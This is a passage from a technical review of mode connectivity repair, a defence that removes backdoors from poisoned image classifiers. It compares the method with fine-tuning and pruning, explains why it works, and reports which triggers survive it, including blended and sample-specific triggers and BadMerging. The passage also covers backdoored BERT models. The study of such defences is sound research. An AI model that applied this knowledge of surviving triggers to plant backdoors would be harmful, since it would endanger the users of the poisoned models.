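The curve had a lower attack success rate than fine-tuning in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Its clean accuracy was higher in 11, equal in 3 and lower in 6. Fine-tuning never beat the curve on both measures in the same comparison.

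The curve's advantage varies a great deal between the pairs. For the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as the curve did. With 1,000 clean images, the two ASRs were 0.8% and 0.9%, a difference of about five images in 5,000. With 500 and 250 images, fine-tuning had the lower ASR. The curve did better on clean accuracy, by 1 to 4 points for most sizes and by 17 points with 50 images.

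The residual networks on CIFAR-10 show the opposite pattern. With 250 clean images, fine-tuning kept 83% clean accuracy but left an ASR of 20%, while the curve kept 77% and left an ASR of 2.3%. Fine-tuning had higher clean accuracy at every clean-set size below 2,500 images. The better choice depends on how much a backdoor matters to the user, but someone worried enough to attempt a repair would probably give up six points of accuracy for that reduction in ASR.

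The strongest evidence for the curve comes from SVHN. With 250 images, the curve and fine-tuning both produced a residual network with 89% clean accuracy, but the attack success rate was 4.3% for the curve and 63% for fine-tuning.

The results of fine-tuning depend heavily on its learning rate, as Zhao and colleagues showed for the VGG networks on CIFAR-10. A rate of 0.05 removed the backdoor quickly but could greatly reduce clean accuracy, while a rate of 0.01 preserved clean accuracy but removed the backdoor slowly. With 1,000 clean images, the lower rate gave higher clean accuracy than the curve but left an ASR of about 40%, whereas the table above lists 0.9% for fine-tuning the same network with the same number of images. The fine-tuning results therefore partly reflect the chosen settings, and better settings might have narrowed the gap on SVHN.

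Zhao and colleagues instead take this sensitivity as a reason to prefer a method that works over a range of settings. A defender can't see the ASR, so they can't find out which learning rate is right by tuning against the attack. The ten-run test partly supports this argument, because the curve's results barely changed while the learning rate varied by a factor of four. But that test used residual networks and rates up to 0.02, while the fine-tuning test used VGG networks and rates up to 0.05, so the two experiments don't show how the curve would have fared at 0.05.

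### Pruning and the other baselines

The pruning baseline left most of the backdoor in place, with an ASR of 37% to 94% across the four pairs and five sizes. But its clean accuracy was equal to the curve's or higher in 16 of the 20 cases. With 50 images for retraining, pruning gave the VGG network 81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 63% for the curve. The claim that the curve has better clean accuracy therefore holds only against methods that also remove the backdoor.

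This was a weak test of pruning as a defence. The method came from *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016), whose aim was to make networks cheaper to run. A filter is a small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image to detect one feature. The method adds up the absolute values of each filter's weights and removes the filters with the smallest sums:

score of a filter = Σ |weight|, summed over all the filter's weights

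The score doesn't depend on images. A filter that detects the white block can easily have large weights, and if it does, it won't be removed. Zhao and colleagues pruned about 60% of the VGG network's parameters and 20% of the residual network's, then retrained what was left for 100 epochs.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) had already proposed a pruning method designed against backdoors. It relies on the observation that triggers tend to activate neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. The defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons by their average activation, and removes the least active ones first. The first neurons removed respond to nothing, so clean accuracy and the ASR don't change. The ASR falls when the defender next removes the neurons that respond only to the trigger. Further pruning removes neurons that clean images need, and the defender stops when clean accuracy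 has dropped too far. In the paper's experiments, the ASR fell after the removal of between 68% and 82% of the neurons, and stopping once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4% gave networks that were immune to the backdoor.

Zhao and colleagues found that the curve beat pruning by weight size, but they did not compare it with pruning by activity. Later benchmarks made that comparison.

The last two baselines were further behind. Training from scratch gave low ASRs, as expected for a network that has never seen the trigger, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 50% with 2,500 images and about 20% with 50 images. The gap between 50% and the curve's 88% gives an idea of how much of the tampered networks' training the repair preserves. On SVHN, the easier task, training from scratch reached 87% or 88% with 2,500 images. Adding random noise to the weights ruined clean accuracy and left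 ASRs between 42% and 97%.

### The choice of position

The reported position on the curve is t = 0.1 for one pair, 0.2 for two and 0.7 for the fourth. The network at t = 0.1 is mostly w1, while the one at t = 0.7 is 9% w1, 42% control point and 49% w2. In their patent application, Chen and colleagues suggest that positions between 0.15 and 0.2, or between 0.8 and 0.85, offer a good balance. Neither 0.1 nor 0.7 is in those ranges.

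Zhao and colleagues describe each position only as "selected". If they selected it after looking at the ASR, the curve had an advantage over fine-tuning that no real defender would have. This can't have mattered much to the ASR for the residual networks on CIFAR-10, which averaged between 0.8% and 3.2% at all four positions in the ten-run test. It might have mattered more for the VGG networks on SVHN, where the ASR was higher and less regular. Zhao and colleagues give a rule for choosing a position from clean accuracy alone, but they don't apply it separately to each size of clean set in the tables. Each column uses one position for all sizes, so a defender with 50 images might have done better at a different one.

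### Other pairs of endpoints and other data

In the main experiments, both endpoints were trained on the same poisoned images, as could happen if one supplier releases two networks or two people train on the same contaminated public data. Zhao and colleagues also connected two VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different poisoning rates, 30% and 10%. The ASR again fell quickly along the curve away from either endpoint, for both the single-target and all-targets attacks. So the repair does not require the endpoints to share a training set or a poisoning rate.

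The two networks in this test differed in how much of the data the attacker had poisoned. The test didn't cover two networks with different triggers, or a backdoored network paired with a clean one, either of which a user might get by downloading from unrelated sources.

In a repeat of the main experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the curve between two backdoored VGG networks still removed the attack. This is a harder test of clean accuracy because 2,500 images are only 25 per class, and 50 images can't cover all the classes.

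The curve also repaired networks damaged by error injection, an attack that edits a finished network's weights so that a few chosen images receive wrong labels. Zhao and colleagues injected four errors into each of two VGG networks for CIFAR-10. At t = 0.1, none of the four images received the attacker's label, whatever the size of the clean set, and clean accuracy fell only from 92% with 2,500 clean images to 88% with 50. Fine-tuning one of the original networks also removed all four errors, but clean accuracy was lower, ranging from 88% down to 82%. They considered error injection easier to counter than a backdoor, and the results support this, since four memorised mistakes were much easier to erase than a rule learned from thousands of poisoned images.

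The main limitation of the backdoor experiments is that they all used one type of trigger, a white block in the bottom right corner. The network could learn this small, conspicuous pattern as a single local feature. Zhao and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge and the number of tampered networks in experiments that later sections describe. The type of trigger made a large difference in 2025, when Peng and colleagues gave MCR one suspect network and 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. MCR reduced the ASR of a patch-style trigger to 7.62% but left that of a trigger blended into the whole image at 99.01%.

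## Where on the curve does the attack fail, and why does clean accuracy hold?

The attack fails along almost the whole curve between two independently trained backdoored networks. For the VGG pair on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) drops from nearly 100% at one endpoint to nearly zero at t = 0.1, stays low until about t = 0.9, then returns to nearly 100% at the other endpoint. Clean accuracy is close to the endpoints' level near both ends and drops in the middle, more so when the clean set is small.

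### The profile along the curve

The ten-run test on CIFAR-10 residual networks gives the most exact results because Zhao and colleagues measured its curves at four positions. The table shows the means for three clean-set sizes.

| t | Clean accuracy: 2,500 images | 250 images | 50 images | ASR: 2,500 images | 250 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 78.4% | 69% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
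| 0.4 | 80.5% | 62.1% | 40.5% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.6 | 78.8% | 58.8% | 36.9% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 85.4% | 76.8% | 64% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

The ASR is almost flat, and moving further in than t = 0.2 doesn't consistently lower it, which suggests that hardly any of the backdoor is left there. The last few per cent look like ordinary mistakes. At t = 0.6, the networks repaired with 50 clean images misclassify 63% of clean test images. If they misclassified triggered images just as often and one ninth of those errors landed on class 1, the ASR would be 7%, which is more than the actual 3.2%.

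Clean accuracy varies considerably along the curve. Between t = 0.2 and t = 0.6, it falls by 8 percentage points with 2,500 images, 20 with 250 and 32 with 50. The two halves of the curve also differ a little. With 50 images, the networks at t = 0.2 are 5 points more accurate than those at t = 0.8.

For the VGG pair, the backdoor disappears before t = 0.1, a fairly short distance from w1 in weight space. If the curve is 1.55 times as long as the straight line between its endpoints, like the VGG-16 curve of Garipov and colleagues, and bends at right angles to that line, the distance from w1 to the network at t = 0.1 is about 22% of the distance from w1 to w2.

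Models away from the ends of the curve classify triggered images correctly, which suggests that the white block has lost more than its link to class 1. If the block still disrupted the network in other ways, these models would assign triggered frogs to various wrong classes.

### Why accuracy sags in the middle

Zhao and colleagues point out that the midpoint of the curve is the network geometrically farthest from the two endpoints. But distance can't fully explain the drop in accuracy there, because curves trained on the full training set keep a nearly constant test error through the middle.

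With a small clean set, the control point can overfit. Its share of the mixture is largest at the midpoint, so overfitting probably does the most damage there. Near the ends, the network's weights are close to those of an endpoint that already classifies clean images well.

Untampered networks show the same drop in accuracy along the curve, so much of the loss comes from connecting two networks with little data rather than from removing the backdoor.

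### Would any movement of the weights do?

A backdoor might simply be fragile, so that any sizeable change to the weights destroys it. To test this, Zhao and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of the backdoored network at t = 0. They added a random number to every weight, scaled to how much that weight differs between the two endpoints:

noise in weight i ~ Normal(mean 0, standard deviation |w1,i − w2,i|)

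The expected sum of the squared noise over all the weights equals the squared distance between the endpoints, w1 and w2. A typical noisy copy is therefore about as far from w1 as w2 is, and several times farther from w1 than the network at t = 0.1 is.

The noisy copies had low clean accuracy and a high attack success rate (ASR), whereas a repaired model should have high clean accuracy and a low ASR. In a similar test with 50 noisy copies of each VGG endpoint on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy averaged 21% for copies of one endpoint and 24% for copies of the other, while the ASR averaged 97% and 91%, respectively.

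The test shows that distance from the endpoint isn't enough to repair the network and that the direction of movement matters. It also shows that a defender is very unlikely to find a repaired network by chance. But it doesn't show which feature of the curve's direction removes the backdoor. Fine-tuning and moving towards a second trained network also shift the weights in a direction chosen with clean data.

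The high ASR of the noisy copies may also be misleading. A broken network that labelled every image class 1 would have an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%. The noisy residual networks on CIFAR-10 had similar results, with ASRs of 95% and 97% and clean accuracies of 12% and 10%. The noise may have left the trigger detector intact, or it may have pushed the network towards labelling every image class 1. The share of clean images that the noisy copies assign to class 1 would distinguish these two explanations.

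### Clean training never rewards the backdoor

The simplest explanation for the repair is that the training loss depends on how well the model classifies clean images, not on whether it gives triggered images the attacker's label. Training therefore restores the clean accuracy that is missing in the middle of the initial straight line without restoring the response to the trigger.

An experiment on an informed attacker, described fully in a later section, provides good evidence for this. Acting as the attacker, Zhao and colleagues trained a curve and its two endpoints on poisoned data, and the attack succeeded on more than 95% of triggered images all along the curve. They then kept the same endpoints and trained a new curve between them on clean data. Most networks on the new curve, such as those from t = 0.25 to t = 0.75, no longer had the backdoor. Since the endpoints were the same in both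 cases, the difference came from the data used to train the curve.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied a related question without an attacker. They added a 3 × 3 box to CIFAR-10 images at a location that depended on the correct class, so a network could use the box to classify the image and ignore the object. Residual networks trained with the box did much worse when it was moved to a random place, while those trained without it were unaffected.

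Lubana and colleagues could easily find a quadratic curve of low loss between a network that depends on a small visual cue, a box, and one that doesn't. They could not join the two with a straight line of low loss, even after reordering the neurons. They also note that the curve depends on the images used to train it. This is only indirect evidence about backdoors because the box, unlike a trigger, indicates the right answer.

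The training loss can't fully explain why the attack fails, because the same loss sometimes leaves the backdoor in place. Peng and colleagues applied MCR to a residual network with an invisible trigger that varied from image to image, using a slightly fine-tuned copy of the network as the second endpoint. The ASR fell only from 94.91% to 92.06%. They attribute this to the two endpoints lying in the same loss basin, with the loss on triggered images staying low along the curve between them. If the clean loss is already low along the straight line between the endpoints, clean training has little to correct, and because it doesn't penalize the backdoor, the backdoor can survive.

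### The two networks may store the backdoor in different weights

Two networks trained from different random starts can learn to detect the same white block with different neurons. Mixing their weights would then weaken both detectors.

Suppose that neuron 5 in w1 outputs 1 when the block is present, and that the next layer multiplies this by 10 and adds it to the score for class 1. In w2, neuron 9 does the same job. Suppose also that the weights neuron 9 would need for this are zero in w1, and likewise for neuron 5 in w2. On the straight line between the two networks, the weights into neuron 5 shrink to a fraction 1 − t of their original size, and so does the weight out of it. Neuron 9's weights shrink to a fraction t. The block then adds this much to the score for class 1:

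10(1 − t)² + 10t²

The block adds 10 points to the class 1 score at the endpoints, 8.2 at t = 0.1 and 5 at the midpoint. If a frog image without the block scores 7 points higher for "frog" than for class 1, the attack succeeds at the endpoints and at t = 0.1 but fails at the midpoint. If both networks had used neuron 5, the block would have added 10 points everywhere on the line.

More layers make the effect stronger. If a signal passed through 16 layers whose weights had nothing in common with those of w2, only 0.9^16, or about 19%, of w1's signal would remain at t = 0.1. Real networks are more complicated because batch normalisation rescales the signals and the two networks may share some features.

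But the neurons that recognise frogs are in different places too, so mixing should weaken them just as much. Something else must restore the frog detector while leaving the trigger detector weak, and clean training is the obvious candidate.

Evidence from language models suggests that mixing alone can suppress a backdoor. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of several models without any retraining. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, on poisoned data. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and each backdoored model had a different kind of trigger. The table shows the ASR for each trigger.

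| Trigger | Backdoored model | Average with one clean model | Average of all five backdoored models | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| An added sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| A fixed sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Replacement synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 21.5% |
| Words associated with the target label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 41.4% |

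All the averaged models kept a clean accuracy of about 93%. The average of five backdoored models did better than the average of one backdoored and one clean model. Dilution explains this well, because each backdoor had a weight of one fifth in the first average and one half in the second.

But these models differ from the endpoints in MCR in two ways. They all started from the same pre-trained weights, which probably explains why simple averaging didn't harm their accuracy. Each also had its own backdoor, whereas both endpoints in the main experiments of Zhao and colleagues had the same trigger and target label. If two models have the same backdoor in the same weights, averaging them will preserve it.

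Not every backdoor weakens when models are mixed. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers found that some backdoors didn't survive merging, so they designed an attack, BadMerging, with triggers optimised to survive it.

The closest evidence for image classifiers is the first stage of the method that Peng and colleagues proposed. They connected a backdoored network to a copy of itself with the neurons reordered. The copy computes exactly the same function, backdoor included, so the endpoints differ only in where they store it. When Peng and colleagues trained a curve between them on clean data, the loss on triggered images rose sharply along it, while the curve to a fine-tuned copy of the same network left that loss low. The loss on clean images also rose, though. This fits the toy example: storing the same functions in different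 places puts both of them at risk. (The theorem of Peng and colleagues, covered later, also bounds the loss without distinguishing clean images from triggered ones.)

A more direct test would start with two independently trained networks and reorder the neurons of one to match the other before training the curve. If the location of the backdoor matters, the attack should survive over a longer stretch of the curve. Another test would measure ASR and clean accuracy along the untrained straight line, with corrected batch-normalisation statistics. If ASR falls well before clean accuracy, mixing the weights removes the backdoor without training. If the two fall together, training must account for the difference between them on the curve.

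### Forgetting, as in fine-tuning

A network that continues training on new data can forget behaviour that the new data don't exercise. Fine-tuning on clean images can remove a backdoor this way, and for the VGG networks on CIFAR-10 it worked about as well as the curve. Curve training also consists of many updates on clean images, so forgetting probably contributes to removing the backdoor there too.

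Forgetting doesn't explain why the curve did so much better than fine-tuning on SVHN after the same number of epochs. At the same learning rate, each update to the curve moves the networks near its ends much less than a fine-tuning step would. If forgetting depended only on how far clean gradients push a network, those networks should keep their backdoors longest.

Lubana and colleagues suggest why fine-tuning can fail. They argue that two networks rely on different features of the input if the straight line between them crosses a barrier of high loss that reordering neurons can't remove. Fine-tuning often ends at a network joined to the original by a straight line of low loss, so they infer that clean fine-tuning may leave a network dependent on a misleading cue. Their argument supports this inference but doesn't prove it, because the lack of a barrier doesn't guarantee that two networks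 use the same features.

A network can also reach a low ASR without changing much. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) examined networks after several existing defences had lowered their ASR. These networks lay in a different basin from the backdoored network, but were still close to it along a path leading back to the backdoor.

The most plausible explanation so far is that two independently trained networks have a loss barrier between them, so clean training must rebuild ordinary classification along the curve, and it doesn't rebuild the backdoor. Where there is no barrier, little needs rebuilding and the backdoor can persist. This explanation fits the failures with a fine-tuned endpoint and the informed-attacker experiment. It fits the noise test less well, because there the backdoor seemed to withstand damage better than ordinary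 classification did. That conflict disappears if the noisy copies were simply labelling every input as class 1, because clean training strongly penalises that mistake.

### What the input gradients add

Zhao and colleagues proposed a further explanation based on input gradients. An input gradient lists how much the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, so it shows which parts of an image the network is sensitive to. They compared the input gradients of networks on the curve with those of the endpoints, for clean and triggered images separately. For each image they computed

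m = |s − 1| ÷ 2

where s is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The distance m is therefore 0 for gradients with the same direction, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

For the VGG pair on CIFAR-10, the researchers measured the distance from networks on the curve to whichever endpoint was more similar. This distance was consistently smaller for clean images than for triggered ones. They concluded that networks on the curve behave like the endpoints on clean images but differently on triggered ones, which would explain why clean accuracy holds and the attack fails.

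The step from gradients to behaviour relies on a first-order approximation of the loss near an image x₀:

ℓ(x) ≈ ℓ(x₀) + ∇ℓ(x₀)·(x − x₀)

Two networks with similar gradients will have similar losses near x₀ only if the first term, ℓ(x₀), is also similar. Zhao and colleagues assume this term is constant along the curve, because mode connectivity produces curves of nearly constant loss. For clean images, the assumption roughly holds near the ends of the curve but less so in the middle, where accuracy drops.

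The assumption fails for triggered images as soon as the repair works. Suppose an endpoint gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.999 and a repaired network gives it 0.01. The cross-entropy for that label is 0.001 at the endpoint and 4.6 in the repaired network. The first term alone accounts for the change in behaviour, regardless of the gradients.

The comparison also does little to explain why the repair works, because any network without the backdoor, including one trained from scratch, would probably respond to a triggered image differently from a backdoored one. The gradients do give a second sign, independent of the predicted labels, that the change is concentrated on triggered images.

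### Choosing a position without knowing the trigger

A defender can measure clean accuracy at any position on the curve but can't measure the attack success rate without the trigger. Published experiments use widely varying positions.

| t | Where it was used | w1 | θ | w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | VGG on CIFAR-10 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.2 | Residual networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 64% | 32% | 4% |
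| 0.27 | VGG on CIFAR-10, against an informed attacker | 53% | 39% | 7% |
| 0.4 | The two-stage method of Peng and colleagues | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 0.7 | VGG on SVHN | 9% | 42% | 49% |

The value of 0.4 isn't directly comparable with the others, because Peng and colleagues use it on two successive curves and repeat the process three times. For networks trained without labels, they use 0.25. They found that moving towards 0.5 removes more of the backdoor but also reduces clean accuracy more.

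Zhao and colleagues recommend choosing a network by a tolerated loss of clean accuracy rather than by a fixed position on the curve. If an endpoint has accuracy a, the defender picks a network on the curve with accuracy a − Δ. They suggest a Δ of 6 percentage points when the defender can measure accuracy on a full test set, and 10 when only the clean set is available and the defender estimates accuracy by five-fold cross-validation. BackdoorBench also has a setting for the tolerance on clean accuracy.

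The larger tolerance makes sense because small clean sets give noisy accuracy estimates. If 250 images are split into five parts and the true accuracy is 80%, the estimate from each 50-image part has a standard error of about 5.7 points. Pooling the five parts reduces this to about 2.5 points, so a defender could easily misjudge a drop of 6 points.

The rule depends on the attack success rate falling before clean accuracy does, which is least certain when clean data are scarce. The first VGG endpoint on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 85%, so a tolerance of 6 points allows 79%. With 2,500 clean images, the network at t = 0.1 reaches 88%, and the defender can choose a point further along the curve. With 250 images, it reaches only 77%, so the defender has to stay closer to the endpoint, where more of the backdoor may remain. With 50 images, accuracy at t = 0.1 is 63%, which is too low even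 for a 10-point tolerance.

This danger arises with the SVHN residual network, whose first endpoint has an accuracy of 94.6%. With 50 clean images, the network at t = 0.2 has an accuracy of 82%, below either limit. A defender following the rule would move back towards the endpoint, although the ASR at t = 0.2 is already 16%. With so few images, it would be safer to set a minimum t, such as 0.2, and accept the accuracy there, or to collect more data.

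A defender who expects an informed attacker has another reason to choose a point farther from the endpoints, because that attack narrowed the range where the repair works to roughly t = 0.25 to 0.75. With 2,500 clean images and two independently trained endpoints, t between 0.25 and 0.3 is a reasonable compromise.

High clean accuracy does not show that a repair has removed the backdoor. When Peng and colleagues tested MCR against the invisible trigger, clean accuracy fell by only a third of a percentage point, but the attack still succeeded 92% of the time.

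## What changes when the defender has only one model?

Most people who download a network get a single set of weights, so they have to make MCR's second endpoint themselves. They usually start from the suspect network, which leaves the two endpoints close together or identical. The straight line between them then has little or no loss barrier, so training on clean data does much less to move the curve away from the backdoored weights. One-model repair still removes some backdoors, but it works more like fine-tuning than like the two-model method, and some triggers work almost as well afterward.

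### Substitutes for the missing model

Zhao and colleagues proposed fine-tuning the suspect network on clean data, then training a curve between the original and the fine-tuned copy. BackdoorBench does this by default, and Peng and colleagues did so in 2025. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) instead put the same backdoored model at both ends of the curve in *Neural Attention Distillation*, where they compared MCR with their own repair method. Their method trains the suspect network to match the internal activity of a fine-tuned copy.

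A defender could also train a second network from scratch on the clean set. It would be independent of the suspect network and free of its backdoor, but it would classify poorly. A small residual network that Li and colleagues trained this way on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images reached only 61% accuracy. Reordering the neurons in a copy of the suspect network, covered in a later section, gives an endpoint without this loss of accuracy.

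Two downloaded models may not provide two useful endpoints, because one may be a lightly altered copy of the other. Zhao and colleagues recommend treating two tampered models that are close in weight space as a single model. A defender can check by measuring the clean loss halfway along the straight line between them, after recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics. If the loss there is hardly higher than at the ends, the second model adds little.

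### The same model at both ends

If both endpoints are the same network, w, the formula for the Bezier curve becomes

φ(t) = (1 − t)²·w + 2t(1 − t)·θ + t²·w

The two multipliers of w add up to 1 − 2t(1 − t), so

φ(t) = w + 2t(1 − t)·(θ − w)

This curve runs straight from w to halfway towards the control point θ and then back, so positions t and 1 − t give the same network.

The control point θ starts at the average of the endpoints, which here is w, so before training every point on the curve is the original backdoored network. The difference θ − w comes entirely from training on clean images. It is therefore a fine-tuning update, and the network that the defender keeps includes at most half of it.

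The factor of one half doesn't limit how far the repaired network can move, because θ can travel twice as far to compensate. Only the random choice of t separates the procedure from ordinary fine-tuning. Writing s for 2t(1 − t), training minimises the average of

ℓ(w + s·(θ − w))

with s between 0 and 0.5. The clean loss has to be low along a straight line that begins at the backdoored network. Successful training therefore tends to keep the repaired network in the loss basin where it started. A barrier very close to w could escape notice, since only about 11% of random draws give an s below 0.1, but nothing in the objective encourages the curve to cross one.

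The first steps are also small. The average of s over all positions is one third, so with plain gradient descent θ initially moves about a third as far per step as a fine-tuned network would at the same learning rate. The network at t = 0.3, the position Li and colleagues used, moves 42% as far as θ, so its early steps are about 14% as long as in fine-tuning.

The earlier example with two weights shows the extreme case. There, the barrier between (1, 0) and (0, 1) pushed θ outwards. If both endpoints are (1, 0), the loss and its gradient are zero from the start, so θ never moves and the curve remains a single point.

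### A fine-tuned copy at the far end

Now let the second endpoint be w + δ, where δ is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. The curve becomes

φ(t) = w + 2t(1 − t)·(θ − w) + t²·δ

The control point starts halfway between the endpoints, at w + ½δ. If d is the distance and direction that training moves it from there, the same curve is

φ(t) = w + t·δ + 2t(1 − t)·d

Before training bends the curve, the network at position t is the backdoored network plus a fraction t of the fine-tuning update. The table shows how much of each kind of update the network contains at the positions used in published experiments.

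| t | Same model at both ends: share of θ − w | Fine-tuned copy, before curve training: share of δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

Bending the curve adds to these amounts only if it lowers the clean loss. Lubana and colleagues noted that fine-tuning often ends at a network joined to the original by a straight line of low loss. In that case, the curve has no barrier to go around. In the two-weight example, a fine-tuned copy might sit 0.1 units further along the circle of zero loss. The loss halfway along the straight line from the original to the copy would be about 0.000006, some 40,000 times smaller than the loss halfway between the two distant endpoints.

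This also changes which part of the curve is safest. Two independently trained endpoints are equally backdoored, so the defender looks for a repair between them. With a fine-tuned copy, any repair that fine-tuning achieved is at the copy's end of the curve, and most of that repair is lost near w. Suppose the trigger adds 10 points to the score for class 1 in the original network and 4 points in the fine-tuned copy, changing evenly along the straight line between them. If a frog image scores 7 points higher for "frog" than for class 1 without the trigger, the attack fails in the copy. But the trigger still adds 8.5 points at t = 0.25 and 7.6 at t = 0.4, so the attack succeeds at both.

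The backdoor may still disappear within this basin. The basin is defined by the loss on clean images, and the loss on triggered images can rise while the clean loss stays flat. Fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor this way. But when the endpoints are close together, the curve no longer has to rebuild the network's ordinary abilities, so removal depends on whether training on clean images happens to disturb the backdoor.

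### What the curve added in the 2020 test

Zhao and colleagues tested one-model repair on a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned the backdoored network for 100 epochs on 2,000 clean images and used the result as the second endpoint. They then trained curves with clean sets of different sizes. On the curve trained with 250 images, the attack failed on every triggered image at t = 0.25.

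The fine-tuned endpoint was already free of the backdoor and had higher clean accuracy than the network at t = 0.25, so a defender would have done better to use the endpoint without training a curve.

The repair also used more clean data than the 250 images, because producing the endpoint took 2,000. A defender with only 250 would have to fine-tune on those, though in the main experiments even fine-tuning on that few removed nearly all of the backdoor from a VGG network.

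Training the curve may still have helped remove the backdoor. At t = 0.25, the untrained straight line includes only a quarter of the fine-tuning update, so the backdoor might survive there. Testing the network w + ¼δ would show whether it does. If the attack fails on that network, training the curve was unnecessary.

A harder case would have been more informative, such as the residual network on SVHN, where fine-tuning with 250 images left much of the backdoor in place. Repairing that network from a single model would have shown whether a curve can succeed when its fine-tuned endpoint still has the backdoor.

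Zhao and colleagues also applied the one-model method to a network with injected errors. The curve removed the errors quickly and kept clean accuracy high, but in their main tests, fine-tuning alone had also removed such errors.

### Which substitute works better?

Li and colleagues compared both substitutes on six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and the reflection attack on German traffic signs. They used a small wide residual network and 5% of the clean training data, trained each curve for 100 epochs, and reported results for the network at t = 0.3. The table gives the ASR for each repair, with ordinary fine-tuning for comparison.

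| Trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning | Curve, same model at both ends | Curve to a fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small checkerboard in a corner (BadNets) | 100% | 17.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Small square computed from the network (Trojan) | 100% | 71.8% | 41.3% | 53.3% |
| Random pattern blended into the whole image (Blend) | 100% | 36.6% | 64.3% | 70.7% |
| Corner grid and added noise, with correct labels (CL) | 99.2% | 75.1% | 33.0% | 42.7% |
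| Faint stripes across the whole image (SIG) | 99.9% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 7.3% |
| Artificial reflection (Refool) | 95.2% | 14.4% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| Average | 99.0% | 37.4% | 25.6% | 31.8% |

The fine-tuned copy gave an ASR 1 to 12 percentage points higher in all six cases. Clean accuracy differed by at most 1.3 points. Li and colleagues concluded that using different endpoints doesn't improve MCR. If the two substitutes were equally good, all six results would favour the same one only about 3% of the time, so the difference is probably real, at least in this setup.

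One possible reason is that a fine-tuned copy already fits the clean images, so the loss along the curve starts lower and its gradients move θ less. But the experiment covers only substitutes made from the suspect network, so it can't show whether a second, independently trained network would have helped.

These results also count against a simple version of the same-basin explanation. The curve with the same model at both ends nearly eliminated the checkerboard and stripe attacks, even though its endpoints were as close as possible. It also had a lower ASR than fine-tuning for every trigger except the blended pattern. With 20% of the clean training data, MCR stopped almost all of the attacks, while the ASR after fine-tuning was about 10 points higher.

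More training may partly explain why a curve made of scaled fine-tuning updates does better than fine-tuning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every two epochs, so the weights probably moved very little after the first few epochs. The curve was trained for 100 epochs with the settings in its published code. Fine-tuning on a schedule that keeps the weights moving for as long would show whether the random positions themselves help.

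For the blended pattern, the network on the curve was a worse repair than the fine-tuned endpoint, if that endpoint behaved like the fine-tuning baseline. The network at t = 0.3 had an ASR of 71%, compared with about 37% for the baseline. But for the Trojan and CL triggers, the network on the curve had a lower ASR than either endpoint, so training the curve did more than mix the two endpoints.

### A trigger that survives along the whole curve

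A poor choice of position on the curve can't explain every failure. In tests by Peng and colleagues, MCR failed against SSBA, a sample-specific attack with an invisible trigger. For this attack, they plotted the loss on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label, across the plane containing the curve from the backdoored network to its slightly fine-tuned copy.

The loss stayed low along the whole curve. Every network on it still gave triggered images the attacker's label with high probability, so choosing a position other than t = 0.4 would not have removed the backdoor. The formula for a fine-tuned endpoint supports the same-basin explanation. Slight fine-tuning makes δ small, and without a barrier d stays small too, so the whole curve remains close to the backdoored network.

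But that loss rose sharply when the second endpoint was a neuron-permuted copy. The network, trigger and clean data were the same, so the change of endpoint caused the difference. This is the best evidence that a nearby endpoint can itself make the repair fail. It doesn't test the original two-model method, though, because a permuted copy computes exactly the same function as the suspect network, and a separately trained model doesn't.

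### How much of the later weakness comes from having one model?

Part of the gap between the 2020 results and later ones must come from the triggers. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, Peng and colleagues found that one-model MCR reduced the ASR to 2.01% for a white square in the corner, but left it at 97.87% for a cartoon image blended into the whole picture. The white square closely resembles the trigger of Zhao and colleagues, whose two-model repair of a residual network reached 0.6% with the same number of clean images. For this trigger and this kind of network, repair with one model was nearly as effective as repair with two.

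Other evidence also points to the trigger. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *DECK* that most repair methods target small, fixed patches and work less well when a trigger covers the image and varies with it. They tested seven existing methods, including MCR, on six such attacks. The best method left an average ASR of 14.58%.

Having only one model seems to matter more for VGG networks. Peng and colleagues used a 19-layer VGG network with batch normalisation and poisoned 5% of its training images with the white square. One-model MCR left an ASR of 55.21%, whereas the two-model repair of a 16-layer VGG network in 2020 left 1.1%. These are the most closely matched one-model and two-model results for VGG networks, but the networks differed in depth and poisoning rate, and the repaired networks came from different positions on the curve.

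Li and colleagues and Peng and colleagues also took their clean images from the training set instead of using unseen test images. The backdoored networks had probably fitted most of these images already. This matters little when two distant endpoints have a barrier between them, because the loss on the barrier is high even for familiar images. It matters much more with one model, because only the loss on those images moves the weights, so a one-model defender should use new images if possible.

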